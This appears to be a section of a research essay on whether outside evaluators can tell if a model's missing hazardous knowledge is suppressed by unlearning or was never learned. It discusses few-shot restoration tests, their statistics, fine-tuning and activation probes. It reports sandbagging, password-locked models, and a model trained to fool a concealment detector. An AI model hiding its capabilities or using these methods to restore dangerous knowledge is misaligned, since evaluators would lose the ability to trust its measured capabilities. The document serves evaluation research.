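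Yoon and colleagues suspected that sentence form mattered more than topic, and tested this on TOFU by making a model forget the full names of certain authors. They then fine-tuned it either on other facts about the same authors or on questions that asked for the full names of different authors. To measure how alike two sentences are, they used

$$\mathrm{Sim}(s_1, s_2) = 1 - \frac{d(s_1, s_2)}{\max(|s_1|, |s_2|)},$$

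where $d$ is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one sentence into the other and $|s|$ is a sentence's length. The average similarity to the test questions was 0.45 for the questions about different authors and 0.23 for the facts about the same authors. After 50 steps of gradient ascent, facts about the same authors restored none of the names, even with long relearning. Questions about different authors restored them after a few updates.

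These experiments changed the weights, so a prompt may not have the same effect, but they give a tester a reason to try both same-topic and same-form examples. For the Tarn Vela lighthouse, a same-topic example might ask what the local cheese is made from, and a same-form example might ask what year a lighthouse on another island opened. The same-form example can teach a never-trained model little except the format, but in an unlearned model it might also lift a suppression tied to the wording. The tester should therefore compare the gain from same-form examples between the two models rather than simply subtract it as a format effect.

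To control for new content, a tester can scramble the examples by shuffling the answers among the questions. *A foundation model of numerical intelligence with cross-disciplinary generalization* (2026) reports a similar control for a model that forecasts numerical series. Correctly paired examples led to better forecasts than mismatched pairs, corrupted values or no examples, so the model was learning from the relations in the examples. If scrambled examples do not help an unlearned model, the result is hard to interpret. False answers do not teach the correct ones, but they are also poor evidence that the prompt comes from the guidebook, so they may fail to lift the suppression as well.

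Cloze scores should appear alongside multiple-choice scores, because a gain that appears only in multiple choice may come from clues in the options.

The last control is to average the scores over several random draws of examples, in several orders. Each new set of examples is another chance to lift the suppression, but a search over prompts can also raise the score of a model that has unlearned nothing. In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), researchers fine-tuned a copy of a small Llama model until it had overfitted to the WMDP biology questions, and optimized a prefix to raise the score. The prefix raised the ordinary model's score on the same questions from 39.9% to 53.8%. A few hand-picked sets of examples would have a much smaller effect, but if a tester keeps the best of 20 sets for the unlearned model, the reference model should get the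 best of 20 as well.

### Sampling error

A score on a finite set of questions is uncertain even if the model and the prompt stay the same. For accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions, the standard error is

$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

With the 868 questions of the stricter WMDP set and accuracy near 35%, $\sigma = \sqrt{0.35 \times 0.65 / 868} \approx 0.016$, or 1.6 points. A gain is the difference between two scores, so if the scores are independent, its standard error is $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$, about 2.3 points. $D(k)$ is the difference between two gains, so its standard error is $2\sigma$, about 3.2 points. To be significant at the 5% level, $D$ must exceed $1.96 \times 3.2$, or about 6 points. In the Tarn Vela table, the 5-point difference at two examples would not be significant with 868 questions, but the 17-point difference at four would.

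Smaller tests need much larger differences, about 19 points with 95 questions at the same accuracy. Sondej and colleagues' scores are more precise because they are based on probabilities, which vary less from question to question than right-or-wrong marks. Deeb and Roger ran their test twice on 157 questions and calculate a margin of error of at most 5.5 points for a single score.

Using the same questions for all four scores reduces the error. A model that answers a question correctly without examples usually also does so with them, so much of the random variation from the choice of questions cancels. If the correlation between the two sets of answers is 0.5, the threshold for $D$ falls from about 6 points to 4.5. A tester can estimate the actual error by repeatedly sampling the questions at random with replacement, computing $D$ on each sample, and taking the range that covers the middle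 95% of the results.

The choice of examples adds error that asking more questions does not reduce. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 4 points across draws of examples, which is small compared with the changes that Xie and colleagues found from reordering alone. A score from one draw then has a standard error of 4.3 points, mostly from the choice of examples. Averaging ten draws reduces the standard error to about 2 points.

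Testing many prompt lengths also increases the chance of a false positive. If a tester tries five lengths and counts a pass at any of them as a positive result, the chance of a false positive rises from 5% to about 23% if the scores are independent. The tester should choose in advance which length will decide the result, or set a stricter threshold for each length.

A test with a 6-point threshold would detect a real difference of 6 points only about half the time. For an 80% chance of detection, the real difference has to be about 9 points. That is roughly the whole gap between the unfiltered Deep Ignorance model and the filtered ones on the stricter questions, so a single run with 868 questions on models of that size could miss complete restoration about one time in five.

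## What the test can show about an unknown model

In most experiments so far, the researchers knew why each model lacked the knowledge, but an outside evaluator usually does not. Suppose a closed model does badly on virology, and its developer says it filtered virology out of the training data. The claim is plausible, since most frontier laboratories use at least basic data filtering, according to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, but it is hard to check. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering harmful text, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how they removed it, how much there was or how they judged the result.

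### Two explanations for the same failure

Let $S$ be the hypothesis that the weights store the knowledge and something suppresses it, and $N$ the hypothesis that the model never learned it. A restoration test ends either in a gain on held-out facts, beyond what the controls explain, or in no gain. Bayes' rule converts the evaluator's initial probability for $S$ into a new one:

$$P(S \mid \text{gain}) = \frac{P(\text{gain} \mid S)\,P(S)}{P(\text{gain} \mid S)\,P(S) + P(\text{gain} \mid N)\,P(N)}.$$

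Suppose a gain appears in 40% of suppressed models and 5% of never-trained ones. These figures are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. An evaluator who starts at even odds would put the probability of suppression at $0.40 / (0.40 + 0.05)$, or 89%, after a gain, and at $0.60 / (0.60 + 0.95)$, or 39%, after no gain.

A gain in score after the model sees examples multiplies the odds that its knowledge is suppressed by eight, but the lack of a gain lowers them by only a little more than a third. A model can hardly produce many held-out facts unless its weights store them, but its score can stay flat either because it lacks the knowledge or because the knowledge is suppressed in one of the many ways that examples don't lift. O'Brien and colleagues note a similar limit in their own attacks, which can set only a lower bound on a model's worst behaviour.

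The starting probability matters as much as the result. The next table uses the same invented rates.

| Probability of suppression before the test | After a gain | After no gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 47% | 7% |
| 20% | 67% | 14% |
| 50% | 89% | 39% |
| 80% | 97% | 72% |

An evaluator who initially gave suppression a 10% chance would still think, after seeing a gain, that the developer was slightly more likely to be right than wrong. Repeating the test after a flat result may not help. If the suppressed models that showed no gain would resist any set of examples, as RMU models mostly do, further flat results give the evaluator no new reason to believe the developer.

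The real rates could be much less favourable than 40% and 5%. Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Ignorance*, applied five unlearning methods to three models to make them forget Harry Potter, Star Wars and William Shakespeare. Examples in the prompt restored almost nothing on average, whatever the method. There is even less evidence about never-trained models, and in the 16-shot comparison on the Deep Ignorance models, the filtered models ranked above the circuit-broken ones. If a gain appeared in 10% of models suppressed by circuit breaking and 20% of never-trained models, it would be evidence for the developer, and an evaluator who started at even odds would have to lower the probability of suppression to 33%.

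A gain is more convincing when the questions ask for facts that a model is unlikely to guess. If an ignorant model had a 2% chance of guessing each answer to 20 open questions about exact dates and names in the Tarn Vela guidebook, it would get five or more right about four times in 100,000. On 20 four-option questions, it would get five right on average by guessing. Five correct dates and names would therefore make luck a very unlikely explanation, and the evaluator would only have to worry about faults in the set-up, such as an example that gave an answer away.

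A leaky filter complicates the choice between $S$ and $N$. Facts that got through the filter are in the weights and nothing suppresses them, so the model should state many of them without examples. A leak would therefore produce a score that starts somewhat above chance and rises slowly as examples are added. A score that starts at chance and jumps after a few examples suggests suppression.

A convincing gain from few-shot examples contradicts the claim that the model lacks the knowledge, but the developer may still have run a filter. The gain also doesn't establish that the developer used unlearning, because refusal training can suppress answers too, as can sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms in an evaluation. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) starts from the problem that a model hiding an answer and a model that never knew it can give the same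 wrong reply.

### Substitutes for a reference model

To calculate the gain over a never-trained model, the evaluator needs an otherwise identical model that never learned the domain. Peleg and colleagues conclude that there is "no true oracle" for what a model knows, because training such a model costs too much. Berta and Cerquitelli, in *Eraserhead at SVELA*, add that evaluators rarely have the original training data or know how the developer did the unlearning. Evaluators therefore have to use a substitute, and each substitute biases the result differently.

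An older model from the same developer probably shares much of the newer model's training data and style of answering. But if the developer filtered only the newer model's training data, the older model learned the domain, so it stands in for the original model rather than the never-trained one. A sharp fall in score from the older model to the newer one would show that the developer had intervened, but not whether by filtering or unlearning.

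If the developer filtered the training data of both models, the older model is the right kind of reference, but it is probably less capable and so will learn less from examples. Suppose that eight examples raise the tested model's score by 10 points and the older model's by 3, when an equally capable filtered model would have gained 8. The evaluator would calculate a difference of 7 points instead of the correct 2. With 868 questions, the threshold for significance is about 6 points, so the evaluator would report suppressed knowledge in a model that may have none.

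An open model of similar ability is easier to find, but "similar ability" is a loose criterion. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) gives a typical range of 40% to 90% for frontier models on benchmarks of hazardous knowledge, depending on the domain and question difficulty. Scores of comparable models can easily differ by more than the 9 points or so by which filtering changed the Deep Ignorance models' scores on the stricter WMDP questions. Few open models come with their training data, so the substitute's training history may be as unclear as the tested model's. The Deep Ignorance models have a known history, but with 6.9 billion parameters they probably learn far less from a prompt than a frontier model would.

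The evaluator can also use the tested model as its own reference by repeating the test in a neighbouring domain that the developer does not claim to have removed. Equal gains in virology and bacteriology would suggest that the examples had only improved the format of the answers. This control fails if the unlearning also affected the neighbouring domain. In tests by Diamant and colleagues, examples raised the score of Zephyr with ELM by up to 29 points on WMDP biology and by up to 65 on harmless questions about neighbouring topics. Subtracting the second gain from the first would have given a negative number, even though the model still held a lot of suppressed knowledge. Filtering can cause the same problem because it removes some neighbouring text along with its target. A more distant domain avoids this but resembles the target less, so a difference in gains may only reflect a difference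 in subject.

Peleg and colleagues had a similar problem: they needed questions that models certainly could not answer. They used questions about TOFU's fictitious authors, and all ten models they tested scored 0%. An evaluator could likewise measure how much examples help with an invented subject, which cannot be in any training data. But an invented subject has few links to the rest of a model's knowledge. In a real field, a model never trained on the subject can combine the examples with general biology to rule out some answers, so testing with an invented subject would underestimate how much the examples are likely to help.

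Discoveries published after the model's training data ends would make a better comparison. They use the same vocabulary as older discoveries and connect to the same general knowledge, but the model cannot have stored them. If examples about virology help much more with older discoveries than with newer ones, stored knowledge is the natural explanation. The evaluator would have to match the two sets for difficulty and would need a reliable cutoff date for the training data.

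### Obstacles on deployed systems

Customers of a commercial model send their prompts to a system that contains the model and other components. Safety training may cause the model to refuse a prompt containing 16 solved virology questions because it resembles an attempt to extract dangerous information. A refusal isn't evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, so the evaluator should count refusals separately from wrong answers. If the model refuses less often when given more examples, its score can rise because it has become more compliant.

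Separate classifiers may also screen prompts and replies. O'Brien and colleagues expect such screens to stop many, but not all, prompt attacks on closed models. If a screen blocks the prompt, the examples never reach the model, and the restoration curve is flat whatever the model's weights contain. To check for this, the evaluator can follow the same examples with a question about cooking. If the system blocks that prompt too, the examples triggered the block.

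Many companies do not disclose the instructions they place before each prompt or let customers control how the system samples its answers. If they also withhold token probabilities, the evaluator cannot use cloze scoring or compare the probabilities of the four answer letters. Repeated sampling can bring out answers that are missing from a model's single most likely reply, as Zhang and colleagues found with their baseline, so a system that samples widely may give some suppressed answers without any examples. To account for this, the evaluator can ask every question many times with and without examples, alternating the two kinds of prompt in case the company updates the model during the test.

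A system that searches the web can look up the held-out facts. O'Brien and colleagues showed that filtered models can use a passage about the filtered subject, so a search tool would produce a large gain in a model with no knowledge of the subject if the examples made the system more likely to search. Questions about recent discoveries also help here, because a right answer would show that the system had searched.

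Developers can also train a model against the test itself, for instance by including few-shot prompts in the forget set. Dingeto trained a model to defeat a detector that uses its activations. The model still reached 71% accuracy when the prompt contained a trigger, but it answered badly without the trigger, and its activations no longer showed which answers it recognized. A prompt-only test gives the evaluator much less information than the detector had, so it is presumably easier to defeat. Keeping the questions and examples secret would make this harder but would not prevent it.

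### Detecting unlearning from outputs

An evaluator with black-box access could look for traces of unlearning instead of trying to restore the knowledge. In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to tell unlearned models from the originals, and report more than 90% accuracy even on prompts unrelated to what the models had unlearned. The larger models were easier to detect.

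Their classifiers used either the text of a reply or the model's last activations before it scores the next token, which most customers cannot see. The activations gave the clearer signal, according to the conference poster by Chen, Pal and colleagues. An online summary of *Unlearning Isn't Invisible* gives figures for text alone. The table shows the percentage of correct decisions about models unlearned with RMU. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. UltraChat is a collection of ordinary conversations.

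| Tested model | Classifier's training prompts | WMDP | MMLU | UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Half WMDP, half MMLU | 93 | 79 | 68 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | WMDP only | 95 | 52 | 55 |
| Yi-34B | Half WMDP, half MMLU | 94 | 96 | 87 |

The WMDP results are unsurprising, since RMU often produces gibberish there. The Yi-34B results are more useful to an evaluator because they suggest that an outsider could detect unlearning without knowing which subject the developer removed. For Zephyr-7B with RMU, text alone gave only 54% on MMLU, whereas NPO was detectable in 99% to 100% of cases.

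If these figures are for single replies, as the set-up suggests, even 54% accuracy may be useful. A majority vote over 1,000 independent replies would be right more than 99% of the time if the classifier errs equally often on both kinds of model, so low accuracy is not the main problem.

The main problem is that the classifier learns from an original model and its unlearned version. An evaluator of a closed model has neither, so they must rely on a classifier trained on other models, which may not transfer. The poster reports high accuracy across models for RMU, but this result is for classifiers that read activations, and the summary says those trained on Llama transfer poorly.

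Chen, Pal and colleagues also distinguished unlearned models from models that still had the knowledge, whereas this test needs to distinguish them from models that never had it. A classifier might flag a filtered model simply because it differs from an unfiltered one. It might also correctly detect circuit breaking in a model that had been filtered first, like some of O'Brien and colleagues' models, and the evaluator would then wrongly accuse the developer of lying about the filter.

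*Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks* (*FUMA*; Mou, Deepak and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a model's outputs contain little information about which individual fact it has unlearned. Llama-2-7B unlearned a single question and its answer, and an attacker had to pick that question out of five. GPT-4, judging from the model's replies, was right 22.5% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The best attack with access to the weights was right 99% of the time. Unlearning one fact probably disturbs a model much less than unlearning all of hazardous biology, which may be why Chen, Pal and colleagues found clearer traces.

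Berta and Cerquitelli worked on a task closer to the evaluator's problem. Their classifier had to decide whether a small model had retained, forgotten or never seen facts about fictional people. It learned from labelled cases, using statistics of the scores the model gave to possible tokens. Its macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives each of the three categories equal weight, was between 0.28 and 0.33. Random guessing would score about 0.33 if the categories were equally common. The task's official baseline recognized retained facts well but did poorly on the other two categories, which an evaluator needs to tell apart.

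Dingeto's results are better, though they concern concealment rather than unlearning. A detector used only a model's outputs to distinguish questions whose answers the model was hiding from questions it could not answer. The probability that the detector ranked a hidden answer above an unknown one was 0.65 for a model trained to sandbag, 0.85 for a password-locked model and 0.86 for a circuit-broken one. The last two gave wrong answers with low confidence, which made them easier to detect. When a model conceals an answer confidently, detection from outputs falls towards chance.

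Unlearning can also push a model's performance below that of a model that never learned the material. *ForgetMark* (2026) uses this to mark ownership of a model. The owner makes the model unlearn a small set of key–value pairs, so that it gives the values an unusually low probability after their keys, and can later measure this deficit through queries. An outsider doesn't know the keys, but can look for a similar deficit in the target domain. A model that must choose a letter on each of 868 four-option questions would rarely score below 22% by guessing. To score that low consistently, it has to recognize the right answers and avoid them. The evaluator would need to shuffle the options first, because a model that always chooses the same letter can also score below 25%. Most unlearned models that have to answer score close to chance, so this sign would be rare.

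### What greater access adds

Fine-tuning on harmless text is the most informative of the alternatives, because either result substantially changes the probability that knowledge was suppressed. In the experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, training on Wikipedia articles restored the knowledge in circuit-broken models and left the filtered models unchanged. Suppose, again with invented figures, that such training restores the knowledge in 90% of suppressed models and appears to do so in 5% of never-trained ones. Starting from even odds, recovery would raise the probability of suppression to 95%. No recovery would lower it to about 10%, compared with 39% after a few-shot test that showed no improvement.

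The training can be brief, since Xu and colleagues found that minimal fine-tuning easily restored the behaviour of models that had appeared to forget. Training on text about the target domain is harder to interpret because it also teaches the model about that domain, so the evidence lies in how quickly the model improves. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, whereas researchers had usually undone earlier safeguards within several hundred steps.

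An outsider can sometimes fine-tune a model without having its weights. Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models on their own text, and Wikipedia articles would probably pass a check for dangerous content. If an evaluator could get only one concession from a developer, fine-tuning access might be the best one to ask for.

Reading activations helps only in some cases. Dingeto's method presents a question with its options and measures which option the model recognizes as correct. It found the right answer 93% of the time in the password-locked model and 90% in the circuit-broken one, even though both gave wrong answers. After RMU, the figure fell from 85% to 39%, close to the 35% for questions that the model had never been able to answer. Dingeto counts this as erasure, meaning that no prompt or password recovers the knowledge, but accepts that fine-tuning may still recover some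 of it. The method cannot tell erased knowledge from knowledge that a model never had, so after RMU the evaluator would still have the same two hypotheses. For a deployed model, the method also needs a copy from before the developer altered it.

Peleg and colleagues subtract a model's activations on an anonymized question from those on the original question, and repeat this for many questions about one subject. The differences point in similar directions if the model knows the subject and scatter if the subject is invented. This separated Harry Potter from TOFU's invented authors in all ten models. Gradient ascent left the pattern nearly unchanged in Llama-3-8B, although the model's replies no longer overlapped with the right answers at all. That is promising evidence of suppression, but the study included no filtered model. Filtered models can still recognize the field a question belongs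 to, so their activations might fall somewhere between the two patterns.

An audit of the training data checks the developer's claim directly. Auditors could read the filter's code, search the corpus for terms it should have removed, and examine a sample of the documents it kept. Of the kinds of evidence discussed here, only an audit could establish a model's history even after perfect unlearning. However, the auditors have to trust that the corpus they are given is the one that produced the weights, and they may miss knowledge that came by another route, such as synthetic text from an unfiltered model. Because an audit and a few-shot test check different things, an evaluator can combine their results. An audit that found a working filter might lower the evaluator's initial probability of suppression from 50% to 10%, and a gain on the few-shot test would then raise it to 47% instead of 89%.

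### The best case for the test, and against it

The test seems to work best when the developer has used light unlearning and the evaluator has facts that nobody could guess. Sondej and colleagues almost completely reversed two unlearning methods with five examples. Zhang and colleagues recovered many forgotten answers by stressing words in the question, though they needed the original model to choose the words. Developers have a reason to keep unlearning light, because heavier unlearning damages other abilities. The test costs little and doesn't need the company's cooperation. Anyone who doubts a positive result can send the same prompts and see the answers, which they can't do with a classifier's verdict or a confidential audit. A dozen correct, obscure facts would seriously undermine a public claim that a model contains no knowledge of a subject.

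The strongest case against the test is that it works on light unlearning by developers who took no precautions but fails on RMU and often on circuit breaking. Both methods are public, so a developer who wanted to pass off suppression as filtering could use either. The test also offers little to an honest developer, since a flat curve does little to confirm that a filter worked, and leftover biology knowledge or clues in the answer options might even make a filtered model look suppressed. Nobody has measured how often the test misses suppression or wrongly reports it in models of the size that companies now sell, so an evaluator has no basis for setting a threshold. A regulator who could demand a few-shot test could probably also demand fine-tuning on harmless text, which separated the Deep Ignorance models in the expected direction when solved examples did not.
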